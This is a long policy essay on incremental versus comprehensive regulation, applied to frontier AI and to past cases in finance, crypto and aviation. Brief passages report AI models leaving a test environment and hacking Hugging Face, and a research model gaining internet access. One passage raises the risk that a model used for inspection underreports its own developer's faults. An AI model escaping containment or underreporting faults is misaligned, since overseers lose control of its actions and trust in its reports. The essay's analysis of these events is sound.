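Regulators could also use AI. Suppose a developer keeps records of a million agent sessions a month, ten of which contain a serious breach of the rules, and an agency's staff can read 2,000. If they choose at random, they have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. Now suppose an AI system screens all the records, flags 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other sessions. The staff receive nine real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, and can read them all. It would then be practical to require regular inspection of all sessions.

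The error rates in this example are invented. A regulator would have to measure the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows how many breaches the system has missed. An agency that uses a developer's model to inspect the same developer also has to consider whether the model underreports faults in its own work. Using several companies' models would reduce that problem, unless the models have the same weaknesses.

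Xavier notes that public bodies are already under pressure to adopt AI for inspection, fraud detection and policy analysis. He cites research showing that they benefit only if they also change their routines, structures and culture. An office that adds AI screening but still inspects each company once a year will gain little from it. Dror's teaching machines had the same limitation, because a school that bought one still had to work out how to reorganise its lessons.

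### What a pause achieves

OpenAI is one of two companies that have recently paused some of their most important work. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That system may matter more than the pause, because a regulator with the power to order a halt would need a company able to carry it out.

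Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

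The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explained that this assumes the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the later training run starts from a better position. The estimate is in effect equivalent to work continuing at about 94 per cent of its normal speed during the six weeks. Lifland thought the result was slightly too low. If all research had stopped as well, dangerous capabilities at Anthropic would presumably have been postponed by close to six weeks.

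The group's estimates for Amodei's waiting period are higher, because a company would have to wait again after each new model.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait throughout** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60–90-day wait throughout** | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

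Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The figures in the table depend on developers applying the wait consistently, and Lifland called it generous to assume that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not confirm its assumptions. They gave the same reason for the small effect, that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

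Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wanted development to stop. The offer is certainly a weak way to slow AI down. But Anthropic gave security and alignment as the reasons for its six-week delay, and staff gain the full six weeks to improve both for the next model. They gain only two or three days before the more dangerous models that may follow. A pause can therefore protect a particular model quite well while hardly changing when the larger danger arrives.

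### Stable, decaying or new

| Instrument | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Training-compute thresholds** | Decaying, but still useful for deciding which models to examine |
| **Controls on shipping chips** | Fairly stable, with regular repairs and some smuggling |
| **Controls on remote access to chips** | New, with little evidence so far |
| **Monitoring of models** | Decaying |
| **Embedded evaluators** | New, and dependent on the companies' consent |
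| **AI-assisted inspection** | New, and largely untried on frontier developers |
| **Company pauses and waiting periods** | New, voluntary and weak unless research slows too |

Continuity of means therefore fails in both ways, though not for every instrument. Chip controls have lasted best because chips are physical and come from few suppliers, whereas thresholds have weakened because developers found another route to the same abilities. An official who only adjusted thresholds each year would have been unlikely to think of putting evaluators inside the companies, so Dror's case for a wider search is strong here. The next step can still be small, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted outside evaluators. A law requiring other frontier developers to do the same would mostly extend an existing practice, though it would also remove the companies' freedom to end it.

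## Do small steps entrench existing policy?

In his warning about inertia, Dror claimed that governments tend to keep existing policies even when better ones are available, and that administrators who believe in small steps become even less likely to change anything. Researchers have gathered a great deal of evidence for the first claim since 1964. The second is harder to test because it requires comparing officials who hold the belief with similar officials who don't.

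If policy stays the same for reasons unrelated to anyone's belief in small steps, persuading officials to give up that belief will not make them act.

### The pull of the existing option

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* by giving 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire in class. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students chose from a neutral list of four divisions, while others read that the commission already used one of the four. When the existing budget gave 70 per cent to cars, 52 per cent of students chose that division. Only 18 per cent chose it from the neutral list, and 16 per cent chose it when the existing budget was different.

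In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, 46 of 66 options were most popular when presented as the status quo and least popular when presented as an alternative to it. They estimated that if two options were equally popular on a neutral list, making one of them the status quo would give it 59 per cent of the choices. With four equally popular options, the existing one would get 38.5 per cent and each of the others 20.5 per cent. The existing option's relative lead over each rival therefore grows with the number of rivals. This complicates Dror's case, because the wider search he recommended could make existing policy harder to replace.

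Another task is closer to Dror's worry about changing conditions. Students leased aircraft for an airline after reading a good economic forecast, then chose again for the following year after reading a bad one. Changing the fleet cost nothing, but 79 per cent of the 28 students who chose between a small and a large fleet kept the one they had. In the bad year, 57 per cent of them had the large fleet, compared with 43 per cent of a second group that read the bad forecast first. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

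The students were answering hypothetical questions for no money, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in real decisions, such as Harvard employees' choice of health insurance. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, with plans published in advance. The researchers calculated that the original study had on average only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They still found the bias in three of the four questions, most strongly in the one about the safety budget, but little sign of it when people chose the colour of a car.

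Politicians seem more prone to status quo bias than the people who elect them. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, 377 of whom completed the one on the status quo. The politicians were more likely than other people to stick with a policy when it was described as the existing one. They were also more inclined to persist with a course of action because they had already spent money on it.

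None of these experiments varied what people believed about small steps, so they support only Dror's first claim. One of them, by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, even supports Lindblom. Students had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. Those who read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, and those who read 300,000 gave it 200,000. The inherited allocations differed by 200,000, but the new ones differed by only 47,000. If later commissioners inherited those two new allocations and reacted in the same way, the difference would shrink to about 14,000. Frequent revision can therefore gradually remove the bias, provided officials really reconsider the policy each time.

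Samuelson and Zeckhauser pointed out that the first decision is often to recognise that there is a decision to make. Outside a laboratory, nobody gives officials a questionnaire listing the alternatives, so they may not notice that they have a choice. Researchers can easily miss these cases too. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) argued that scholars of public policy have concentrated on what governments do and largely neglected what they leave undone.

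### Reforms that most people would like afterwards

Voters with no such bias may still reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even if everyone is rational, willing to take risks and correct about the reform's total effect.

Suppose 100 workers are voting on freer trade. Forty work in an industry that will certainly benefit, and each of them will gain 0.2. Of the other 60, 20 will move successfully into that industry and also gain 0.2, while 40 will lose 0.2. All 60 know these numbers, but none knows which group they will be in. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, so each has an expected loss of about 0.07. All 60 vote against the reform and it fails, although 60 of the 100 workers would have gained from it.

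Uncertainty can also produce the opposite mistake. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 10 workers are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90 workers, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 expects a small gain of about 0.015, so everybody votes for a reform that harms 70 of them. But those 70 soon find out that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. Workers who reject a good reform never find out who would have gained, so they have no new reason to reconsider and the reform stays rejected.

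Making the reform smaller does not solve this problem. If all the gains and losses in the first example were halved, each of the 60 workers would still expect a loss and vote no. They would also oppose a trial that could show who would gain, because they would foresee that the 20 winners among them would then join the other 40 in voting for the full reform. A trial in another region, where these workers have no vote, could avoid their opposition if they could learn from its results which kinds of worker gain.

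Compensation is another solution. The 60 winners gain 12 in total and the 40 losers lose 8, so the winners could repay every loss and still have 4 left. But the losers would have to trust the winners to pay after the vote, when the winners would be in the majority and no longer need the losers' votes.

Fernandez and Rodrik thought this model helped explain trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed the reforms against the wishes of business, which became the reforms' strongest defender once they were in place. In each case it had been hard to predict which firms would do well. The examples fit the model, but four countries with authoritarian governments are a narrow basis for a general theory.

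### Organisations slower than their surroundings

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, examines inertia in organisations rather than voters. Customers, courts and governments prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organisation can do both only if it repeats the same routines from day to day, and those routines make it hard to change. A tax office that changed its procedures every month, for example, would be adaptable but too unreliable to be useful. On this view, inertia is partly a by-product of qualities that people want.

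*Organizational Ecology*, a teaching text on the theory, lists other causes of inertia, including past investments, managers' limited information, internal politics, the legitimacy that an organisation may lose by changing, and agreement within the organisation about how it does things. Of the causes it lists, only this agreement could owe much to a belief in small steps.

Hannan and Freeman defined structural inertia relative to the environment. An organisation is inert if it reorganises much more slowly than conditions around it change. Suppose an agency needs two years to rewrite its procedures. That is fast enough for a technology that changes noticeably once a decade. But if the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in those two years. An agency that worked well with older technologies can therefore become inert when it meets AI, even if its staff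 think and work exactly as before.

### Long waits and sudden jumps

Political scientists use "friction" to mean everything that makes it hard to turn a problem into a policy, such as the competition for legislators' attention and the votes a bill has to pass. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared several decades of government records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, friction was greater at later stages of policymaking, so politicians could discuss a new problem more easily than they could change a law or a budget.

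Friction delays policy changes and makes them larger. Suppose a problem grows by 1 unit a month and a government acts only when its policy is 12 units behind. The government then changes policy once a year, by 12 units. If friction triples and the government acts only when it is 36 units behind, it changes policy every three years, by 36 units. Policy moves the same distance in the long run, but the average shortfall rises from about 6 units to about 18.

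Budgets seem to behave like this. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that budgets in many Western democracies had a great many tiny changes and occasional very large ones. If officials adjusted spending continually in response to many separate pressures, most yearly changes would instead be moderate, and together they would form roughly a bell curve. The observed pattern appeared in both presidential and parliamentary systems, although local governments had fewer sudden jumps. In most systems, increases were more abrupt than cuts.

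Jones and colleagues described the pattern as a power law, a formula in which very large changes are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Jones and another of the researchers later co-wrote *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), which warned that the graphs often used to identify power laws can mislead. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general pattern. *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending* (Breunig, Koski and Mortensen, 2010) found a similar mixture of small, medium and large changes in Denmark and the United States, although the two countries have very different institutions.

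Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued that the pattern arises because governments ignore many signals until the pressure is too great, then overreact to the latest one. The many tiny changes look like Lindblom's small steps, but the moderate changes that regular correction should produce are too rare. Governments that muddled through more consistently would have fewer long waits and sudden jumps.

### Is belief in small steps to blame?

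In *Lindblom's lament*, a 2011 article in *Policy and Society*, Michael Atkinson asked whether incrementalism causes the pull of the status quo. The article begins with Lindblom's later disappointment. In *Inquiry and Change* (1990), Lindblom compared enlightenment to a train that makes every stop but always arrives late. He thought governments considered even fewer options than incrementalism implies, and he blamed social conformity, inequality, concentrated media and governments' control of information.

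Atkinson agreed that incrementalism does not cause inertia. Officials who follow Lindblom's method change policy a little, so the method does not explain why policy often stays the same. Atkinson found better explanations in psychology and in political institutions, particularly in George Tsebelis's theory of veto players. These are the people or bodies who must all agree before policy can change, and change becomes harder as their number grows and their views move further apart.

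The size of a step may not matter to veto players. Suppose present policy is at 5 on a scale, one chamber of a legislature wants 3 and the other wants 6. The first will reject any move upwards and the second any move downwards, so even a change of 0.1 fails. If present policy were at 0, both chambers would prefer anything between 0 and 6 to present policy, and a large change could pass at once. Lindblom expected modest proposals to get past vetoes more easily than bold ones. That can be true when veto players want to move policy in the same direction but disagree about how far. Making a proposal smaller doesn't help when they want to move policy in opposite directions.

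Atkinson did not think incrementalism was always adequate. He found it hard to imagine a sufficient measured response to the collapse of a cod fishery or to institutionalised discrimination. He also defended incrementalism as a method, whereas Dror worried about the effect of its reputation. An official can cite Lindblom to excuse inaction, even though Lindblom recommended taking small steps.

The budget studies make it unlikely that such excuses are a main cause of inertia. Similar patterns appear in countries that train their officials differently, and an American article on administration is unlikely to explain inertia in Danish spending. Officials also have more direct reasons to defend a policy. According to *Policy Competition and Friction*, the people in charge may resist change because they designed the existing policy and think better of it than its critics do, or because they see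 a proposal as a challenge to their authority.

The belief that matters may instead be that governments cannot deal with some of society's most important problems. Stoker, Devine and Prosser (2026) examined this belief in *Policy Fatalism*. People who hold it have little reason to demand either a small step or a large one.

Dror's second claim is most plausible when a small step relieves political pressure without doing much about the problem. Take the government that acts when a problem reaches 12 units, and suppose that public pressure grows with the problem. After eleven months, the government adopts a minor measure that reduces the problem by 3 units but the pressure by 9. Pressure falls from 11 to 2 and takes ten months to reach 12. By then the problem has grown to 18 units, whereas without the minor measure the government would have acted at 12. Officials can do this without believing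 in small steps, but a respected theory that favours them would help officials present the measure as sufficient.

### Large reforms also become entrenched

People adapt to a large reform once it passes. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's model with the same main title, shows that a trade reform encourages workers to move into the industries that benefit. Those workers then vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it had they known all its effects in advance. This helps good reforms last, but it can also build support for bad ones, which weakens Fernandez and Rodrik's expectation that voters will repeal their mistakes.

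New technologies make the danger worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can shape it fairly easily but do not know what harm it will cause. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Governments that write comprehensive rules early may therefore put mistaken guesses about its harms into law. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct cheaply when they learn more.

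The EU's AI Act shows both the risk and a partial remedy. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, along with the threshold for training compute, which has since become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The Act lets the Commission change that threshold without a new law. A comprehensive law can therefore allow small corrections to some of its parts, but its drafters have to guess which parts will need them.

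### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Officials who oppose a large reform because they trust small steps should be willing to accept a small one. If they oppose both, interests or vetoes explain the opposition better than trust in small steps does.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They had been discussing the issue for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

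The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2024, 166 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A government that opposes further talks is not holding out for a gradual approach. The United States is a less clear case because it had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, which an incrementalist might also recommend. But a military power with an interest in such weapons has good reason to prefer a slow process and weak rules, whether or not its officials agree with Lindblom.

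The landmine treaty suggests how much the veto matters. In 1996 a group of governments gave up on getting a ban through the same forum and began negotiating outside it. About 14 months later they had a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons faced the same choice between a quick treaty without the main military powers and a slow process that included them. Repeated rounds of talks may have helped keep them in the slow process, much as a minor measure can relieve the pressure for a larger one. If so, small steps did delay change, although vetoes and military interests are enough to explain most of the 13 years.

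### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules, and that premature regulation would hold back American developers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

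The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The result is also hard to attribute to a belief in small steps. Senators had negotiated a smaller version, with a five-year limit and exemptions for matters such as child safety, but that deal collapsed the day before the vote. Opponents included state officials from both parties, who would have lost power, as well as campaigners for children's safety and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations of their voices. Nobody could say exactly which state laws the moratorium would cancel, so the kind of uncertainty Fernandez and Rodrik describe may have added to the opposition.

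Vetoes do not explain the vote very well either, since removing the measure needed only a majority. Interests explain it better. The Senate preserved existing policy, but that policy left the states free to change theirs, and California, New York and Illinois later passed their frontier AI laws. The moratorium would have restricted that freedom until 2035, however much AI had changed by then.

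## What happened when finance and digital services outran their rules

Governments had spent decades trying to regulate fast-changing industries, above all finance, before frontier AI existed. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, the economist Edward Kane (1981) described this process as a regulatory dialectic, in which firms find a way round a rule, regulators respond with a new one, and the firms then look for a way round that.

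Avoidance in this sense is legal, because firms follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Kane wrote in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2013) that avoidance comes rapidly, whereas new rules usually take considerable time. Officials are also reluctant to ban a product once it is in wide use. In his 1981 paper, Kane wrote that when conditions change faster and become less certain, banks respond sooner and regulators later, which widens the gap between them.

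The dialectic resembles muddling through, since regulators keep correcting their rules as results come in. But Lindblom expected officials to learn from earlier steps, and here each step changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. Kane did not expect a bold reform to end the cycle, because he thought every statute contains loopholes from the start, often put there by lobbyists.

### Interest-rate ceilings and money market funds

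From 1933, US law limited the interest banks could pay on deposits, because legislators believed competition for deposits had pushed banks into risky investments. The ceilings hardly mattered at first. In 1955 banks could pay up to 2½ per cent on savings, more than the 1¾ per cent paid by Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5 per cent and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was frequently raising the ceilings, according to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025).

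One of these small steps, an increase in the ceilings in late 1965, went wrong. Large banks raised their rates to the new maximum at once and drew money away from the savings institutions that financed mortgages. Federal Reserve officials had not expected the banks to move so quickly or to cause this damage. Congress responded in September 1966 by extending the ceilings to the savings institutions.

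The first money market fund opened in 1972. These funds pooled savers' money, bought Treasury bills and other short-term debt, and paid savers the market rate. They were not banks, so the ceilings on interest for savings deposits did not apply to them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation*, which argued for ending the ceilings, reported that investment in the funds grew from about $4 billion in 1978 to $185 billion at the end of 1981. Congress voted to phase out the ceilings in 1980, eight years after the first fund opened. Small banks, savings institutions and the housing industry had opposed repeal, but politicians increasingly saw the ceilings as unfair to small savers.

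This avoidance earned savers interest they had been losing under the rule, but the funds also created a new risk of runs. They aimed to keep each share worth exactly $1 even if their investments lost value, so investors who expected losses had a reason to withdraw first. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) quotes a 1978 book that described how such a run could happen. In 1981 Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker supported making the funds hold reserves, as banks did, but Congress decided against it.

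In September 2008, investors withdrew more than $400 billion from money market funds, and the Federal Reserve made emergency loans to support them. Regulators later let funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. They could not find out that these restrictions made runs worse until the next crisis, in 2020, when the prospect of fees and suspensions made investors leave faster. Regulators largely removed the restrictions in 2023.

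### The credit lines behind the 2008 crisis

Money market funds were also among the main buyers of the debt that started the 2008 crisis. Banks had to hold capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to about 8 per cent of an ordinary loan, or about $8 million for $100 million of loans. A bank could reduce this requirement by moving the loans to a conduit, a separate company that it managed but kept off its balance sheet.

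A conduit typically held assets that lasted three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, debt it had to renew every 30 days or less. Investors bought the paper because the bank promised a credit line if the conduit could not find new lenders. Regulators treated a line of up to a year as low risk, since it covered a temporary shortage of cash and the bank could decline to renew it. Until 2004, banks in the United States did not have to hold any capital against such a line.

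Banks then wrote the terms so that the paper almost always matured before the conduit's assets counted as in default. The credit line, which was supposed to cover only cash shortages, in practice also covered losses on the assets. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks used these arrangements to avoid capital requirements while keeping nearly all of the risk.

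Regulators had a chance to stop this after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its hidden debts came to light. The US accounting board reviewed off-balance-sheet companies and, in January 2003, told banks to include conduits in their accounts. By October, Bank of America's largest conduit had sold a small slice of its expected losses to outsiders, which let the bank keep the conduit off its balance sheet. Such slices came to only about 0.1 per cent of conduits' assets.

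In July 2004 four banking agencies decided that conduit assets would not count towards banks' main capital requirement, even if those assets appeared in the banks' accounts. The agencies set the charge for short credit lines at a tenth of the normal one, so the bank in the example needed $0.8 million of capital instead of $8 million. This was an incremental improvement, because the charge had previously been zero. But banks also learned from it that a full charge was not coming, and commercial paper from conduits doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

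On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Lenders began to pull out of the conduits, and by December the conduits' commercial paper had fallen to $833 billion. Almost all outside investors got their money back, because the banks had to pay. Acharya and colleagues estimated the banks' losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. In the example, a 5 per cent loss would cost the bank $5 million, more than six times the capital it had set aside.

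Banks with less equity used these credit lines more. They did not use a nearly identical guarantee that required full capital any more than other banks did, which suggests they wanted the capital saving. Spain and Portugal charged full capital on conduits, and Acharya and colleagues found that banks there set up none. Closing one loophole did not make Spanish banks safe, however. They still needed a European rescue in 2012, after heavy losses on property loans at home.

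### A risk with no owner

Each agency had a defensible reason for its decisions. The accounting board wanted investors to see what a bank was responsible for. Banking agencies set capital requirements for one bank at a time, and a short-term credit line to a conduit with highly rated assets looked safe for any single bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission allowed money market funds to buy only high-quality debt, and the banks' guarantees gave conduit paper the highest ratings.

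Many conduits could lose their lenders in the same week, and no agency was responsible for adding up what the banks would then have to pay. At the start of 2007, Citigroup managed conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper, more than its $91 billion of core capital. Lindblom expected almost every interest to have a watchdog, but the stability of the whole financial system had no watchdog until Congress created a council for that purpose in 2010.

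Over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties negotiate privately, such as an agreement to pay if a borrower defaults, had even less supervision. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US futures regulator, asked whether they needed new rules, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her inquiry. In December 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. The insurer AIG went on to guarantee huge amounts of mortgage-related debt and could not meet its obligations in September 2008. The government committed about $182 billion to AIG and later recovered the money with a profit. Congress brought the market under general regulation in July 2010, nearly ten years after the exemption.

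Deliberate choice explains more of this lag than inertia does, at least in the United States. Congress and the banking agencies considered and rejected stricter rules in 2000 and 2004. The legal scholar Dan Awrey argues that a belief in self-correcting markets profoundly influenced how the country regulated derivatives. Officials who hold that belief can reject a small restriction as readily as a large one.

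Europe provides a better example of inertia. When European banks adopted international accounting standards in the early 2000s, they had to show conduits on their balance sheets, but most regulators did not change their capital rules. Inertia may also explain why American agencies did not reconsider the 2004 rule while the market doubled. They withdrew the exclusion of conduit assets in January 2010, more than two years after the run.

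### Crypto-assets and MiCA

By 2020 people were trading crypto-assets, digital tokens such as bitcoin, on a large scale. EU laws on securities and electronic money covered only the tokens that fitted their definitions, and each member state treated the rest in its own way. On 24 September 2020 the European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). It would require trading platforms to get a licence and keep customers' assets separate from their own, and it would require reserves behind stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value.

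In May 2022, while the EU was still negotiating, the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed. Its dollar peg had relied mainly on a promise to exchange each token for a dollar's worth of a sister token, and when holders rushed to make the exchange, both tokens became almost worthless. Investors lost about $40 billion. Celsius, which borrowed customers' crypto-assets and lent them out, froze withdrawals in June. The exchange FTX went bankrupt in November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

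MiCA became law in mid-2023. Its stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024, more than four years after the proposal. Member states could let existing firms carry on without a licence until July 2026. The drafters had identified two of the main dangers in 2020, so the delay came more from negotiation and preparation than from ignorance. An earlier start might not have prevented the losses, because these companies were based outside the EU and FTX's executives committed fraud, which was already illegal. MiCA also leaves out crypto lending, the business in which Celsius failed.

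Japan acted sooner and in smaller steps. It began licensing crypto exchanges in 2017, three years after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed, and tightened its rules after thieves took about $530 million from another exchange in 2018. When FTX failed, its Japanese subsidiary was holding customers' assets separately, and those customers could withdraw them from February 2023, long before most other FTX customers recovered anything. Japan had learned from its own failures, as Lindblom would have recommended, but only after Mt. Gox's customers had lost money.

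### The EU AI Act, overtaken twice

The EU's AI Act began as a comprehensive law, which the European Commission's *AI Act* describes as the first of its kind in the world. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and leaves most others alone. ChatGPT made the Commission's April 2021 draft out of date, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

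The AI Act then fell behind a second time, because preparations for it were slow. Companies were to meet the high-risk duties mainly by following technical standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by the time of that update. Governments were also late. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"), reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named the contact points due in August 2025.

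The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, gave these delays as a reason for amending the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply, and postponed them. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators justified the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024.

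In December 2026 the Act stands as follows.

| Part of the Act | Position |
|---|---|
| **Eight original bans** | In application since February 2025 |
| **Duties for general-purpose models** | In application since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Labels for AI-generated content and chatbots** | In application since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for some older systems |
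| **Ban on AI for abusive sexual images** | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| **High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring** | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI inside regulated products** | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The rules for frontier AI are therefore in force, while the part the Commission designed first is not yet in force. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, whereas New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

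The Commission may not have the staff to use these powers well. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

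The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarised an open letter asking the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

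The Act is comprehensive, but the EU now revises it in small steps, which can leave the main difficulty in place. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave more time. People who want stricter rules could make a similar complaint, since postponed rules protect nobody until they take effect.

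The Act also gives some support to Lindblom's claim that small steps can be quick. Enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models began 44 months after ChatGPT's release and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act. California's SB 53, a much narrower law with much weaker powers, took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force, though it built on the bill vetoed in 2024.

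### How twin-engined aircraft crossed the oceans

Aviation has a better record with gradual rules. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that there was about one passenger death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the improvement came from better engineering, but regulators also based many of their steps on evidence about how well the engineering worked.

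From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine failed. As jet engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration raised the limit for qualifying airlines and aircraft to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The 120-minute limit required a rate of about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and the 180-minute limit about 0.02.

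If one engine has failed and the pilot flies on the other for the longest time allowed, the chance of losing the second under the 120-minute limit is 0.05 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, assuming engines fail independently. Under the 180-minute limit it is 0.02 × 3 ÷ 1,000, or about one in 17,000. Regulators allowed longer flights and still reduced the risk, because airlines had to show better results before each step.

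Several things made this easier than regulating banks. An airline needed approval before it flew a new route, but a bank could restructure a conduit first and wait for regulators to react. Engine failures were frequent enough for regulators to measure their rate and rarely killed anyone, so regulators could learn without a disaster. An airline also could not avoid the rule by relabeling its aircraft.

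Incremental regulation has failed in aviation too. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an update of a design it had first certified in 1967. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The change looked small to regulators because they compared the MAX with the earlier aircraft, and they did not fully understand what the software could do.

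Frontier AI resembles finance more than aviation in some of these respects. Most developers can release a model without a licence, and a developer can avoid rules that apply above a compute threshold by training a model just below it. But developers and evaluators can count failed safeguards and unauthorised actions much as airlines count engine shutdowns. A government could require better results on these measures before allowing riskier uses, provided the tests remained reliable as models improved.

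### Dror's conditions in the five cases

| Case | Satisfactory results | Continuity of problems | Continuity of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deposit ceilings** | Failed by 1966 | Failed as savers left the banks | Failed, since ceilings did not reach the funds |
| **Conduits and derivatives** | Seemed to hold until 2007 | Failed as risk moved off balance sheets | Failed as capital ratios became misleading |
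| **Crypto-assets** | Failed by 2022 at the latest | Failed as new kinds of firm appeared | Partly held, since licensing worked in Japan |
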